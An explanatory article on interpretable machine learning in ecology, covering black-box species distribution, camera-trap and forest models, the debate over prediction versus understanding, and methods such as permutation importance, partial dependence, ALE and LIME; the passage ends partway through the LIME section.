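# Interpretable machine learning in ecology: how black-box models are explained and what the explanations have been used for

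## What do ecologists use machine learning for, and what makes a model a black box?

Interpretable machine learning in ecology is the effort to understand why a model fitted to data about species, animals or forests makes the predictions it does. Machine learning methods derive a rule from examples instead of relying on a person to write it. An ecologist supplies a list of places where people have seen a plant, or a set of photographs labeled with the animals' names, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its output matches the examples. The ecologist can then apply the model to unsurveyed places or new photographs. The resulting rule is often far too large for a person to read, and ecologists call such a model a black box.

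### Three tasks

Many ecologists use species distribution models to study where a species lives. These models relate records of the species to the environment where it was recorded, then score how suitable other places are. Ryo, Angelov and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence enhances the ecological interpretability of black-box species distribution models*, built one for the African elephant using records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a public database of sightings and specimens. The records list only places where elephants were found, so the team added 10,000 random background points for comparison. They described every point by climate variables, such as rainfall in the wettest quarter of the year. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave 0.95 to site A, 0.97 to site B, about 2,500 km from A, and 0.34 to site C.

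The elephant model's accuracy looks excellent, with an AUC of 0.98. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen presence above a randomly chosen absence or background point, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The elephant score may be inflated, because background points in places where a species could never live are easy to get right. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoid this problem by scoring each species only within its native range. Their benchmark also shows how much the task has grown, with 5,771 plant species, almost 90 million GBIF records, and 52 variables covering climate, soil, terrain and human pressure. They check the predictions against 53,336 plots where botanists listed every species present, so the absences were observed.

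Ecologists also use machine learning to name the animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras ("camera traps") strapped to trees. A large project can collect millions of pictures. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) describes SpeciesNet, a Google model that sorts such pictures into 2,498 categories after training on more than 65 million labelled images. According to Google's documentation, a separate model, MegaDetector, first finds the animals, people and vehicles in a picture, and SpeciesNet then names the animal. In tests on camera-trap projects held out of the training, SpeciesNet gave a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so about 78 animals in 100 got the right species name. One ecologist is now using it to process some 11 million images from the Serengeti in days, which was more than the project's volunteers could handle.

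Foresters also use machine learning for forest inventories, which are systematic surveys of plots or single trees and are slow to carry out. In France, crews survey about 14,000 plots a year on a 1 km grid (Vautier, Mallet and Vega, 2026, *FLORA*). Vautier and colleagues trained a neural network on 32,052 of these plots to estimate timber volume, tree height and four other quantities from airborne laser scans. The network accounted for 88% of the variation in height between plots and 74% of the variation in volume.

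Single trees are harder to measure. Lößl, Fassnacht and Barkov (2026), in *Sparse tensor networks for individual tree diameter estimation in mixed forests*, estimated the trunk diameter of 804 German trees from drone laser scans. The canopy hides much of the trunk from above, so a model has to infer the diameter from the shape of the whole tree. Lößl and colleagues ran several kinds of model on the same trees, from a plain regression to a network with 5.19 million adjustable numbers, so their study is useful for comparing the models.

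### From a regression line to millions of weights

Suppose a linear regression gives the equation trunk diameter (cm) = 4 + 1.2 × height (m). Each additional metre of height adds 1.2 cm to the predicted diameter, however tall the tree is. If the equation has further terms for crown shape or density, the 1.2 stays the same whatever their values. The coefficient can be read directly because this one number describes everything the model does with height.

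The equivalent for species ranges is logistic regression, which converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Arens and colleagues included a term for each variable and another for its square, so that the model can represent a plant that does best at intermediate temperatures. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a smooth curve. With 52 variables there are 52 curves per species, and since the version in *SAGE* has no interactions between variables, a reader could print all the curves and add up the contributions by hand.

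Even a regression can be hard to interpret, though. Lößl and colleagues fitted one to more than 80 measurements of each tree's laser points, including 21 height percentiles. The coefficient on the 50th percentile gives the effect of raising it while the 45th and 55th stay fixed, but real trees hardly vary that way. A forester can therefore read each coefficient but learn little from it.

A decision tree replaces the equation with a chain of yes-or-no questions. An elephant model might test whether the wettest quarter brings more than some amount of rain, then, if so, whether the coldest quarter stays above some temperature, and so on until it reaches a prediction. A small tree is easy to follow but tends to predict poorly, so practitioners combine many of them. A random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the data, considers only a random subset of the variables at each split, and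 then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote among them. Boosting fits trees in sequence, each one to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Pichler and Hartig (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review for ecologists, attribute the low error of both methods to the principle that many weak models can predict well together even if each predicts poorly alone.

Combining trees also makes the result unreadable. Arens and colleagues grew 1,000 trees for each species, nearly 5.8 million in all, and did not post the fitted single-species models online because of their size. To follow a single prediction, a reader would have to trace 1,000 paths, each with its own questions and thresholds, and average the results. Each step would be easy, but rainfall appears in hundreds of places, with a different threshold and a different set of preceding questions in each, and no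 single number in the forest represents its effect.

A neural network is built from layers of small units called neurons, with each layer feeding the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, which may, for instance, return zero until the sum crosses a threshold. *An Outlook for Deep Learning in Ecosystem Science* (Perry, Seidl and colleagues, 2022) likens a weight to the slope in a regression "in some ways", but a slope multiplies a single input, such as a tree's height, while a weight in the fourth layer multiplies a value already computed from all the inputs. Because of the thresholds, an extra metre of height may change the output a great deal for one tree and not at all for another. The effect of height therefore depends on all the other inputs and on all the weights together.

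With photographs, even the inputs have no ecological meaning on their own, since each is only the brightness of one pixel. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images and the type behind SpeciesNet, slide small grids of weights called filters across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. The sum is high where the patch matches the filter's pattern. According to Perry and colleagues, the first layer tends to learn much the same simple filters whatever the pictures show, such as detectors for stripes or blobs of colour, while later layers become specific to the task. The trunk-diameter network works similarly in three dimensions, passing its filters over a tree cut into 5 cm cubes and skipping the empty ones.

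A model can be a black box even when anyone can inspect it. Google has released SpeciesNet as open source, but a person who examines its weights can learn almost nothing about why it labeled a picture "puma".

The same models side by side, on two of the tasks:

| Model | What there is to read | Plant ranges, mean AUC (Arens and colleagues) | Trunk diameter, share of variation explained (Lößl and colleagues) |
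|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | a coefficient per term | 0.840 | 0.79 |
| Additive model | a curve per variable | 0.838 | not tried |
| Boosted trees | a long sequence of trees | 0.852 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | many independent trees (1,000 per plant species) | 0.859 | 0.80 |
| Neural network (best version) | weights (5.19 million for trunk diameter) | 0.858 | 0.83 |

The gaps are narrow, but their size depends on the measure. On a measure that gives more weight to predicting rare presences correctly, Arens and colleagues found the random forest more than seven points ahead of logistic regression (86.9 against 79.3). For trunks, the network's typical error was 7.3 cm and the regression's was 8.1 cm. Size alone did not help there, since a network with 48.7 million weights did slightly worse than the regression. When Lößl and colleagues separated the trees manually instead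 of automatically, every model in the table rose above 0.92 and the differences nearly disappeared. Ecologists disagree about whether gains of this size justify a model that nobody can interpret.

### How the black boxes arrived

Ecologists began fitting species distribution models in the early 1980s, using simple statistics. Pichler and Hartig describe the later move to machine learning as a change of aim. Classical statistics assumes a model of how the data arose and derives estimates and margins of error from it, whereas machine learning trains a flexible model to predict, without that assumption. Random forests and boosted trees date from around 2000. Neural networks are much older, but became practical at large scale only when researchers started training them on graphics processors, with a breakthrough in 2012.

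Pichler and Hartig counted terms in the ecological and evolutionary literature and found that support vector machines (which separate classes by drawing a boundary between them) led in the early 2000s, boosted trees were popular by the mid-2010s, and neural networks rose after that. The older methods still dominated in practice when they wrote, and they expected trees to remain the main method for tables of variables. The *SAGE* results only partly fit that expectation, since a carefully tuned network now matches the random forest on average AUC.

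The analysis of photographs changed faster. *Towards Automatic Wild Animal Monitoring* (2016) reported that researchers still sorted thousands or millions of camera-trap pictures by hand. *A survey of biodiversity informatics* (2018) cites an early network that named the right species in 38% of cases, after training on 14,346 images of 20 species, and a later one that reached 88.9% on nearly a million images of 26 species. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison with SpeciesNet, but accuracy has clearly improved. Lucas (2020) observed in *A translucent box* that many ecologists used machine learning to predict the natural world and hardly ever to understand it.

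### The vocabulary of explanation

The elephant model that Ryo and colleagues fitted is a random forest, so explaining why site C scores 0.34 requires applying a separate method to the finished model. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and producing it leaves the forest as complicated as before. If they had fitted an additive model instead, a reader could see from its curves how much each climate variable adds to or subtracts from the score at site C. That would be an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough for a person to follow from input to prediction. Researchers in the field use the term loosely. Ryo and colleagues treat "interpretable machine learning" as another name for explaining models in general, whereas Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, reserve "interpretable" for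 models that people can understand by design. The stricter usage is more helpful because it distinguishes these models from those that need a separate method to explain them.

An explanation of the 0.34 at site C is local because it concerns a single prediction. A global explanation summarises the model over many predictions. For the elephant, the variables ranked highest globally were rainfall in the wettest quarter and temperature in the coldest and driest quarters. This ranking does not show why the model gave a particular site its score. Sites A and B have almost the same score, but Ryo and colleagues found different reasons for each, which is unsurprising for places 2,500 km apart.

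Methods also differ in what they need access to. One way to rank the elephant's climate variables is to go through the forest and tally how much the questions about each variable helped to separate elephant records from background points. This method is model-specific because it only makes sense for a model made of trees. One could instead change the rainfall figure for site C, run the model again and see whether the score changes. This method is model-agnostic because it needs only inputs and outputs, and it would work just as well on a neural network. Bent and colleagues note that model-agnostic methods can take a lot of computing and that their results can depend on how one alters the input.

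The last two terms describe the quality of an explanation, which is plausible if it makes sense to experts and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its score. Suppose an explanation for site B attributes most of the 0.97 to heavy rain in the wet season. An elephant biologist may find this plausible, given how much elephants eat and drink. But if changing the rainfall figure leaves the score at 0.97, while changing the temperature figures makes it drop sharply, the explanation is unfaithful, and the biologist's approval could not have revealed that. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a badly built model relies mostly on an odd temperature variable, an accurate explanation of it may look wrong to every expert.

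## Do ecologists need to understand a model that predicts well?

A model can predict well without anyone knowing how it does so, and ecologists disagree about how much this matters. Some want an explanation of any model that informs science or conservation. Others think correct predictions on new data are better evidence than any explanation. Whether an explanation is needed depends on the model's purpose and on how much the new data differ from the data used to train it.

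### Is prediction enough for science?

Lucas thought that ecologists who used machine learning only to predict were missing a chance to learn about the natural world. Many of them regarded the models as black boxes, but Lucas called them "translucent boxes" because a researcher can learn from them through careful examination, although every method of examination has limits. Lucas demonstrated several methods on a model of litter sizes in mammals. The same methods can help a researcher decide whether to trust a model, or one of its predictions, even if the researcher learns no ecology from it.

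Yu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Study becomes insight*, write that ecologists hope to learn which variables have the most influence, what shape each relationship has, and how the variables interact. They reason that because machine learning often predicts better than regression, the fitted model must contain these relationships, and the difficulty is extracting them. Han, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *A synergistic future for AI and ecology*, add a practical reason to understand a model. Machine learning models are often trained on data about one system, and they may fail when something disturbs that system in an unexpected way.

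Suppose frost limits how far up a mountain a plant can grow. Frost increases with altitude, so a model that uses only altitude will predict the plant's present range very well. If the climate warms, the plant can spread uphill, but the model's predictions will stay the same because the altitudes haven't changed. A model that uses frost would predict the uphill spread, given a good forecast of frost.

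Houlahan, McKinney and colleagues (2017), in *The priority of prediction in ecological understanding*, take the opposite view and argue that prediction is the only way to demonstrate scientific understanding. This view is attractive because an ecologist can usually think of several convincing reasons why a population declined, and correct predictions give a way to choose among them. Houlahan (2017), in *Using predictive ability to measure ecological understanding*, proposed a scale on which the field with the largest prediction error has the least understanding and the field with the smallest has the most. Peters had already made predictive ability the standard for judging all scientific theories in 1991, according to *Theory, prediction and application*.

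This standard works for the mountain plant only if the test data come from a different climate. The altitude model would predict well on any plots surveyed today but fail on plots surveyed in a warmer decade. Prediction therefore demonstrates understanding only when the test conditions differ enough from the training conditions to separate the cause from the things that accompany it. Nobody has test data from the climate of 2080. In *Prediction in ecology*, Maris, Huneman and colleagues distinguish predictions that test a theory from predictions that help officials decide what to do, and note that the two face different obstacles. An ecologist testing a theory can pick a place where the answer will soon be known, but an official asking about the next fifty years cannot.

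Ecologists still dispute whether predictive models can identify causes. Advocates of structural causal models, in which the researcher states in advance which variables affect which, have criticised using predictive models for this purpose. Nichols and Cooch (2025), in *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, agree with these critics that relating one outcome to many variables without a causal hypothesis mainly produces ideas to test. But they defend deriving a prediction from a causal hypothesis and comparing that prediction with observations, especially for rates such as survival or colonisation.

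The elephant model that Ryo and colleagues built from climate variables seems closer to the open-ended search than to the hypothesis test. If an explanation of the model ranks wet-season rainfall first, that is a hypothesis about elephants that a biologist still has to test. The ranking itself may also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues simulated a world in which only temperature, rainfall and fire determined the number of species, then added two variables that had no effect but were correlated with the other three. The extra variables distorted the explanations, and they advise ecologists who want to learn about causes to leave such variables out.

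### Paintings as climate maps

A model can predict test data accurately without containing any ecological information. Fourcade and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Paintings predict the distribution of species* by fitting species distribution models to predictors with no ecological meaning. They first reviewed how ecologists choose variables. They argued that online databases of global climate layers encourage researchers to use the same standard set for every species, and that too few researchers examine what the species needs.

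Fourcade and colleagues modelled the distributions of 509 European species with two sets of variables, one describing the real climate and terrain and the other made up of "pseudo-predictors" derived from paintings. A painting laid over a map of Europe gives every place a value, as a rainfall map does, but no plant or animal responds to it. The researchers scored the models by AUC and by the true skill statistic, which is the share of presences predicted correctly plus the share of absences predicted correctly, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Most of the painting models counted as good on these measures, and some scored higher than the models with real variables.

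The likely reason is that places close together tend to have the same species, and neighbouring patches of a painting tend to have similar colours. A flexible model can therefore find combinations of colour that occur mainly where people have recorded the species. If the researcher sets aside a random fifth of the records as a test, most of the test points lie close to training points and have almost the same colours, so the model gets them right because it has in effect memorised where the records are.

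Fourcade and colleagues also varied how spatially independent the test records were of the training records. Tests that required a model to transfer to other areas separated the real variables from the paintings more clearly, on average. They recommend choosing variables according to the species' ecology and judging models only by how well they transfer to distant areas, and they urge great caution about the scores even then. By this standard, the elephant model's AUC of 0.98 is weak evidence that elephants respond to the climate variables in it.

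Both sides of the debate can use the paintings study. A model with no biology in it scored well, which supports the demand to look inside models. But a harder prediction test exposed part of the problem without anyone looking inside, as Houlahan's side would expect. A post-hoc explanation probably would not have done better. An explanation of the painting model would seem absurd only because the reader knows that the variables came from a painting. A real climate layer can also act as a stand-in for location. If temperature in the coldest quarter merely happened to mark out the region where a species lives, an explanation would rank it first and biologists would find that reasonable. The study is better evidence for choosing variables carefully and testing models in distant places than for explaining finished models.

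### The same animals in front of a new camera

A camera trap stays in one place, so all its pictures share a background. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, a network can name the animal correctly by recognising the background. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what the network is meant to recognise. The shortcut stops working once someone moves the camera.

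Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy image classifiers can lose at new sites. They trained networks on pictures from some of twenty camera traps in the American Southwest, then tested them on other pictures from the same sites and on pictures from sites not used in training. The networks misclassified 19% of pictures from the familiar sites and 41% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. Locating animals transferred to new sites much better than identifying them.

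The cropping result complicates the usual account of this study, in which the networks simply learned the backgrounds. Cropping removes most of the background and it halved the errors, so the background clearly interfered. But the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. The remaining gap could come from the background left in the crops, or from differences between sites in lighting, camera angle, distance and the mix of species. The error rates show that the networks failed at new sites, but finding out why requires examining what information they used.

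Those networks are long obsolete. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) repeated the test in *WildIng* with newer models on cropped pictures from the same collection. Most of these models start from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and adapt it to animals.

| Model | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 network, whole pictures | 19% | 41% |
| 2018 network, cropped pictures | 8% | 20% |
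| CLIP Adapter | 21% | 31% |
| WildIng | 16% | 24% |
| WildCLIP | 8% | 16% |

The best of the newer models, WildCLIP, makes about as many errors at familiar sites as the 2018 network did on crops, and somewhat fewer at new sites. Santamaria and colleagues also report a far larger drop in accuracy, from 84.8% to 16.2%, for a model they trained on Serengeti pictures and tested on the American ones. The two places have different animals as well as different backgrounds, so this drop is a poor measure of the background's effect.

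All these models learned from a small number of sites, and results from larger tests are more mixed. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a network trained on biological images and text, on 546 camera traps, and gave it a list of the species to expect at each. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. They then retrained the network on each camera's earlier pictures and tested it on later ones. Over a set of 20 cameras, this lowered the average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. The earlier pictures contained few examples of some species, and both the animals and the backgrounds changed between periods. A more careful method of retraining raised the average to 82.2%.

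Regional models do better. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested DeepFaune-SSA, a model for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animals, on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were not used in its training. The model named the species correctly in 90% of them. Its accuracy was almost the same in savanna, desert and woodland (89–91%), which suggests that it does not depend on the background of any one habitat. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) reports accuracies of 88.8% and 90.6% for two versions of a British model on pictures from a citizen-science project, after removing every sequence that contained a picture from the training archive. In an older study that Fergus cites, accuracy fell from 95.6% at training sites to 68.7% at unseen ones.

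Both regional systems crop the animal before identifying it (cropping also helped in 2018), and both build on networks pretrained on very large image collections. So networks can now perform well at sites absent from their training data, but they don't always, and Jeon and colleagues list how to predict the sites where a model will succeed as an open question. *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, a 2026 paper on a detector for UK mammals, still warns that such models are prone to learning the cameras as much as the animals, and all its own scores come from the same pool of pictures as the training data.

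### Tracing an error

Bent and colleagues want explanation to become a standard part of validating ecological models, because an overall score doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. A detector may mistake ice patches, shadows or wakes for animals, which can distort population estimates. A team that knows its detector mistakes ice for animals can add pictures of bare ice to the training set.

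Sorting a model's mistakes into types can reveal a lot about how it fails, without looking inside it. On the African pictures, SpeciesNet scored 53% and two single-stage detectors, which find and name the animal in one step, scored 55% and 56%, all far below DeepFaune-SSA. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* breaks these scores down. SpeciesNet found an animal in nearly 98% of the pictures but gave a species name in only 57%. When it gave one, it was right 93.6% of the time. In another 32% of the pictures, it returned a correct but vaguer label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo, which the comparison counted as an error because it would not trigger an alert. The single-stage detectors found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures, and named the species correctly in 72% of the pictures where they found one.

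A reserve can use this breakdown immediately to choose a model. SpeciesNet would suit a survey that can accept vague labels, but the single-stage detectors would miss too many animals for almost any purpose. The breakdown does not explain why a model confuses particular species. DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 pictures of aardvarks as giant pangolins, and its most common mistakes often involved infrared pictures taken at night. The network may be responding to a similar body shape or to the grey tones of infrared, and each cause would call for different new training pictures. An explanation could help a team work out which pictures to add.

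### Defending a decision

Officials have to justify their decisions about whether to protect a species, sometimes in court. In 2015 the conservation group WildEarth Guardians asked the US Fish and Wildlife Service to list the Joshua tree, a desert plant, as threatened. The Service refused in 2019. According to WildEarth Guardians, the Service had ignored every available peer-reviewed study that modelled the effects of climate change on the tree, all of which projected that roughly 90% of its present range would become unsuitable by the end of the century. A court ruled against the Service, which refused again in 2023.

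In May 2025 a federal court in California set aside the new refusal as arbitrary and capricious, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *WildEarth Guardians v. U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service*. According to ELR's legal digest, *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service*, the court found, among other things, that the Service had not rationally explained why climate change alone might not endanger the trees and should have considered how climate change affects the suitability of habitat for young trees.

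This case supports advocates of explanation only indirectly. The court required the agency to give reasons for its own decision. It did not rule on whether a model must be understandable, and no machine learning model was at issue. In the earlier case, the Service's mistake was to dismiss models. Still, an agency that relies on a model will face questions like the one about young trees. Joshua trees live a long time, so a model fitted to records of adult trees could score a place as suitable when seedlings can no longer survive there. To answer such a question, an official needs to know what data went into the model and what the score means. Knowing how the model combines its variables would be less useful.

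### What understanding can cost

Some researchers propose that ecologists should use only models that people can follow. This may reduce accuracy, as it did for rare presences in the plant models that Arens and colleagues compared. For a conservation group searching for the last sites of a rare plant, that loss could matter more than having a readable equation. A post-hoc explanation avoids the loss because it doesn't change the black box's predictions.

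Explanations can create false confidence, because a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model works. A team that has looked at twenty sensible explanations may then skip a more informative test at a new site. Bent and colleagues, though enthusiastic about explanations, therefore recommend testing them too. Accuracy scores can also create false confidence, as happened with the painting models, so this risk is a weak reason to avoid explanations altogether, but an explanation should never replace a test on independent data.

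### Where validation is enough

Discarding empty photographs is the clearest case where ecologists don't need to understand the model. Wind and moving grass trigger camera traps, and many projects only want a program to remove the pictures without animals. Fergus describes finding an animal as comparatively easy and much the same task everywhere, while telling species apart depends on the region. The results from Africa support this, since the two systems that begin with the detector MegaDetector found the animal in about 98% of pictures at unfamiliar sites. A project can check for missed animals without knowing how the detector works, by having a person look through a random sample of the discarded pictures. The check has to cover each species separately, because one of the single-stage detectors missed 847 pictures of spotted hyenas, and a survey that relied on it would undercount them.

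Validation is also enough when the test data resemble the cases the model will be used on. Vautier and colleagues trained their timber network on plots from a regular grid across France, so its errors on held-out plots are a fair guide to its errors elsewhere in the same forests, as long as the forests and the laser scans do not change much. Similarly, validation is enough for identifying species at a fixed camera if someone labels a sample of its pictures to test the model. The results of Jeon and colleagues suggest repeating this test over time, since a model that works at a site in one season may fail there in the next.

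Understanding a model becomes more valuable when such a test is impossible. DeepFaune-SSA has classes for gorillas, giant pangolins and bongos, but none of these animals occurs in the three outside collections, so its accuracy on them at unfamiliar sites is unknown. This gap matters because conservationists have used live camera alerts to watch for giant pangolins in Uganda and mountain bongos in Kenya. For such species, it would be useful to have evidence that the network responds to the animal itself, such as a pangolin's scales, and not to the forest around it.

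When a machine acts on a model's predictions, its users need both a measure of the model's accuracy and an explanation of how it works. Fergus suggests that a classifier could control a feeder that gives fertility-control bait to invasive grey squirrels but stays closed to protected red ones, and mentions predator traps in New Zealand that already arm only when their software identifies a target species. Whoever installs such a feeder first has to know how often it mistakes red squirrels for grey ones at that site. An explanation could then help identify conditions missing from the test pictures, such as wet fur or low light.

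A good score on present data is not enough to support claims about causes or forecasts under a future climate. Beery (2026), looking back on ten years in the field in *AI & Ecology*, favours human oversight over full autonomy, describes ecologists' causal understanding as limited, and warns that AI cannot reliably create information that does not exist. No one can check a map of a plant's range in 2080 today, for example, so its value depends on whether the plant responds to the variables in the model. A post-hoc explanation can show which variables the model relied on, but finding out whether frost or altitude actually limits the plant requires experiments or evidence from places where the climate has already changed.

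## How is a model of environmental variables explained?

Most methods for explaining a species distribution model are model-agnostic. An ecologist changes some values of the environmental variables, runs the model again and compares the scores. The methods differ in which values the ecologist changes and how they summarise the new scores, so they suit different questions. Permutation importance, for example, ranks the variables across a whole region, while LIME explains the prediction for a single place.

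### Which variables does the model rely on?

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts once one variable carries no information. The ecologist first measures the model's error on test data. They then shuffle one column, say rainfall, so that every place keeps its own temperature but gets the rainfall of another place picked at random. The column holds the same values as before, but they no longer have anything to do with the places. If the error rises sharply, the model relied on rainfall. A single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky, so the ecologist repeats it *m* times and averages the increases. LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of course slides from the university in Munich, gives the formula:

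$$\text{importance}(j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[R(f,\tilde{D}_j^{(k)}) - R(f,D)\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *D* is the test data, *D̃* is a copy of the test data with variable *j* shuffled for the *k*-th time, and *R* is the average error. Suppose a model misclassifies 6% of test points, and 19%, 22% and 25% after three shuffles of rainfall. The average after shuffling is 22%, so rainfall has an importance of 16 percentage points. If shuffling soil acidity leaves the error at 6%, soil acidity has an importance of zero.

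An importance score is easy to understand, but a score of 16 for rain does not show whether the species does better with more rain or with less. The score also describes the model rather than the species, so altitude would rank high in a model that uses it as a stand-in for frost.

Permutation importance takes little computation because the model doesn't have to be refitted. With 19 climate variables, 3,000 test points and ten shuffles, the model makes 570,000 predictions. Leaving out each variable in turn would mean growing 19 new forests. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the procedure for random forests in 2001. According to XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Permutation Feature Importance*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later proposed the version that works for any model.

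Tree-based models also provide their own importance rankings. Gini importance measures how much the questions about each variable help to sort the records, and split importance counts how often each variable appears in the questions. Yu and colleagues tested these rankings on a simulation in which they had set the weights of temperature (0.6), rainfall (0.3) and fire (0.1). When the model also contained the two variables that had no effect, split importance recovered the order slightly better than the other measures. Without those two variables, Gini and split importance were both more accurate than permutation importance. This is one simulation with three causes whose effects add up, so it does not settle which measure is best. It suggests, though, that permutation importance is popular more because it works on any model than because it is more accurate.

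### How does the score change as a variable rises?

A ranking that puts rainfall first leaves open whether the species needs a minimum amount of rain, prefers a middling amount or tolerates anything above some threshold. A partial dependence plot shows the shape of the relationship. To find the height of the curve at 500 mm, the ecologist sets rainfall to 500 mm in every record, leaves the other variables as they were, runs the model on all the records and averages the scores. They repeat this at 600 mm, 700 mm and so on, and join the points. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives the formula, which Friedman introduced in 2001:

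$$\hat{f}_{PD}(x_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1, x_{i,2})$$

The sum runs over the *n* records. *x₁* is the rainfall the ecologist chose, and *x₍ᵢ,₂₎* stands for the values of the other variables in record *i*. A curve with 50 points drawn from 10,000 records takes 500,000 predictions for each variable.

A partial dependence curve is an average, so it can hide opposite effects. Suppose that more rain raises a plant's score in hot places, where water evaporates quickly, and lowers it equally in cold places, where the soil becomes waterlogged. If the data contain as many hot places as cold ones, the two effects cancel and the curve is flat. An ecologist who looked only at this curve would conclude that rainfall made no difference. Apley gives a mathematical example in which a model multiplies two variables centred on zero, and the partial dependence of each is zero everywhere.

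Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots guard against this by showing one curve per record instead of the average, so the hot places would appear as rising lines and the cold places as falling ones. They need no extra computing, because the partial dependence plot already required the same predictions. With thousands of records the lines are hard to tell apart, so an ecologist would draw a sample of them, or colour them by temperature to see whether it separates the rising lines from the falling ones.

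### Accumulated local effects

Setting rainfall to 2,000 mm in every record creates some records of places that do not exist, such as a desert with the rainfall of a rainforest. The model was not trained on such places, and its scores for them can distort the partial dependence curve. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid this by changing each record only slightly.

The ecologist divides the range of rainfall into intervals, usually with the same number of records in each. For the records between 400 and 500 mm, they run the model twice, once with rainfall at 400 and once at 500, and average the differences in the score. They do the same in every other interval. Adding up the average differences from left to right gives the curve. If the score rises by 0.05 in the first interval, by 0.03 in the second and not at all in the third, the curve climbs to 0.05, then to 0.08, and then stays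 level. Finally, the ecologist shifts the whole curve so that its average is zero. In Apley's notation:

$$\hat{f}_{ALE}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n(k)} \sum_{i \,\in\, N(k)} \left[f(z_k, x_{i,2}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,2})\right] - c$$

Each interval *N(k)* runs from *z₍ₖ₋₁₎* to *zₖ* and contains *n(k)* records. The outer sum stops at *k(x)*, the interval that contains *x*, and *c* is the shift.

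Apley tested the method on an artificial relationship, Y = X₁ + X₂², using 200 points where the two variables were strongly correlated. The data contained no points with a low X₁ and a high X₂, the equivalent of a desert with rainforest rain. Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values of both variables, because the tree's predictions were far off where there were no data. The ALE curves came close to the true line for X₁ and the true parabola for X₂. Apley then repeated the test 50 times with neural networks and noisy data. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were useless.

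ALE works here because it takes the difference between the model's scores at the two ends of each interval. The X₂² part of the formula is the same at both ends, so subtraction removes it and leaves only the change due to X₁. Averaging the model's scores for the real places in each interval would mix the two effects, because places with a high X₁ also have a high X₂.

ALE plots also take less computation. Each record needs two predictions regardless of the number of intervals, so 10,000 records take 20,000 predictions, compared with 500,000 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points. For two variables at once, an ALE plot takes 1/625 as many predictions as a partial dependence plot.

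Despite these advantages, Yu and colleagues found that partial dependence recovered the true relationships in their simulation better than ALE did, although it became much less reliable once they added the variables with no effect. Their results probably differ from Apley's because Apley's two variables lay almost on a line, whereas temperature, rainfall and fire were only partly correlated in the simulated world. Ecologists can check which case applies to their data by plotting their variables against each other before choosing a method. Neither curve is enough when variables interact strongly. In Apley's example of two variables multiplied together, ALE gives a parabola and partial dependence gives a flat line, and Apley thinks it is unclear which is more meaningful. It is better to plot the joint effect of the two variables.

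### Why did this place get this score?

An official deciding about one reserve needs to know why the model gave that reserve its score, and a curve averaged over a continent may not apply there. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one under similar conditions. A random forest may need all of its 1,000 trees to describe a species across Africa, but a short equation may give almost the same scores for conditions close to those in a single reserve.

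For a table of climate variables, LIME works like this:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the reserve's row, each with different values for some of the variables.
2. Run the black-box model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the real reserve.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear regression with only a few variables, to the weighted copies and their scores.

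The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. A negative coefficient on summer temperature means that, near this reserve, hotter summers lower the score. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The first part is the weighted squared difference between the black box *f* and the simple model over the altered copies *z*. The second part, Ω, penalises complexity, which in practice limits the number of variables. *D* is the distance between a copy and the real row *x*, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A copy identical to *x* has a weight of 1, one at distance σ has 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. Doubling σ would raise the last weight to 0.37, giving that copy much more influence on the coefficients. The explanation therefore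 depends on the user's choice of σ, and there is no obvious value in ecology when the variables are measured in degrees and millimetres.

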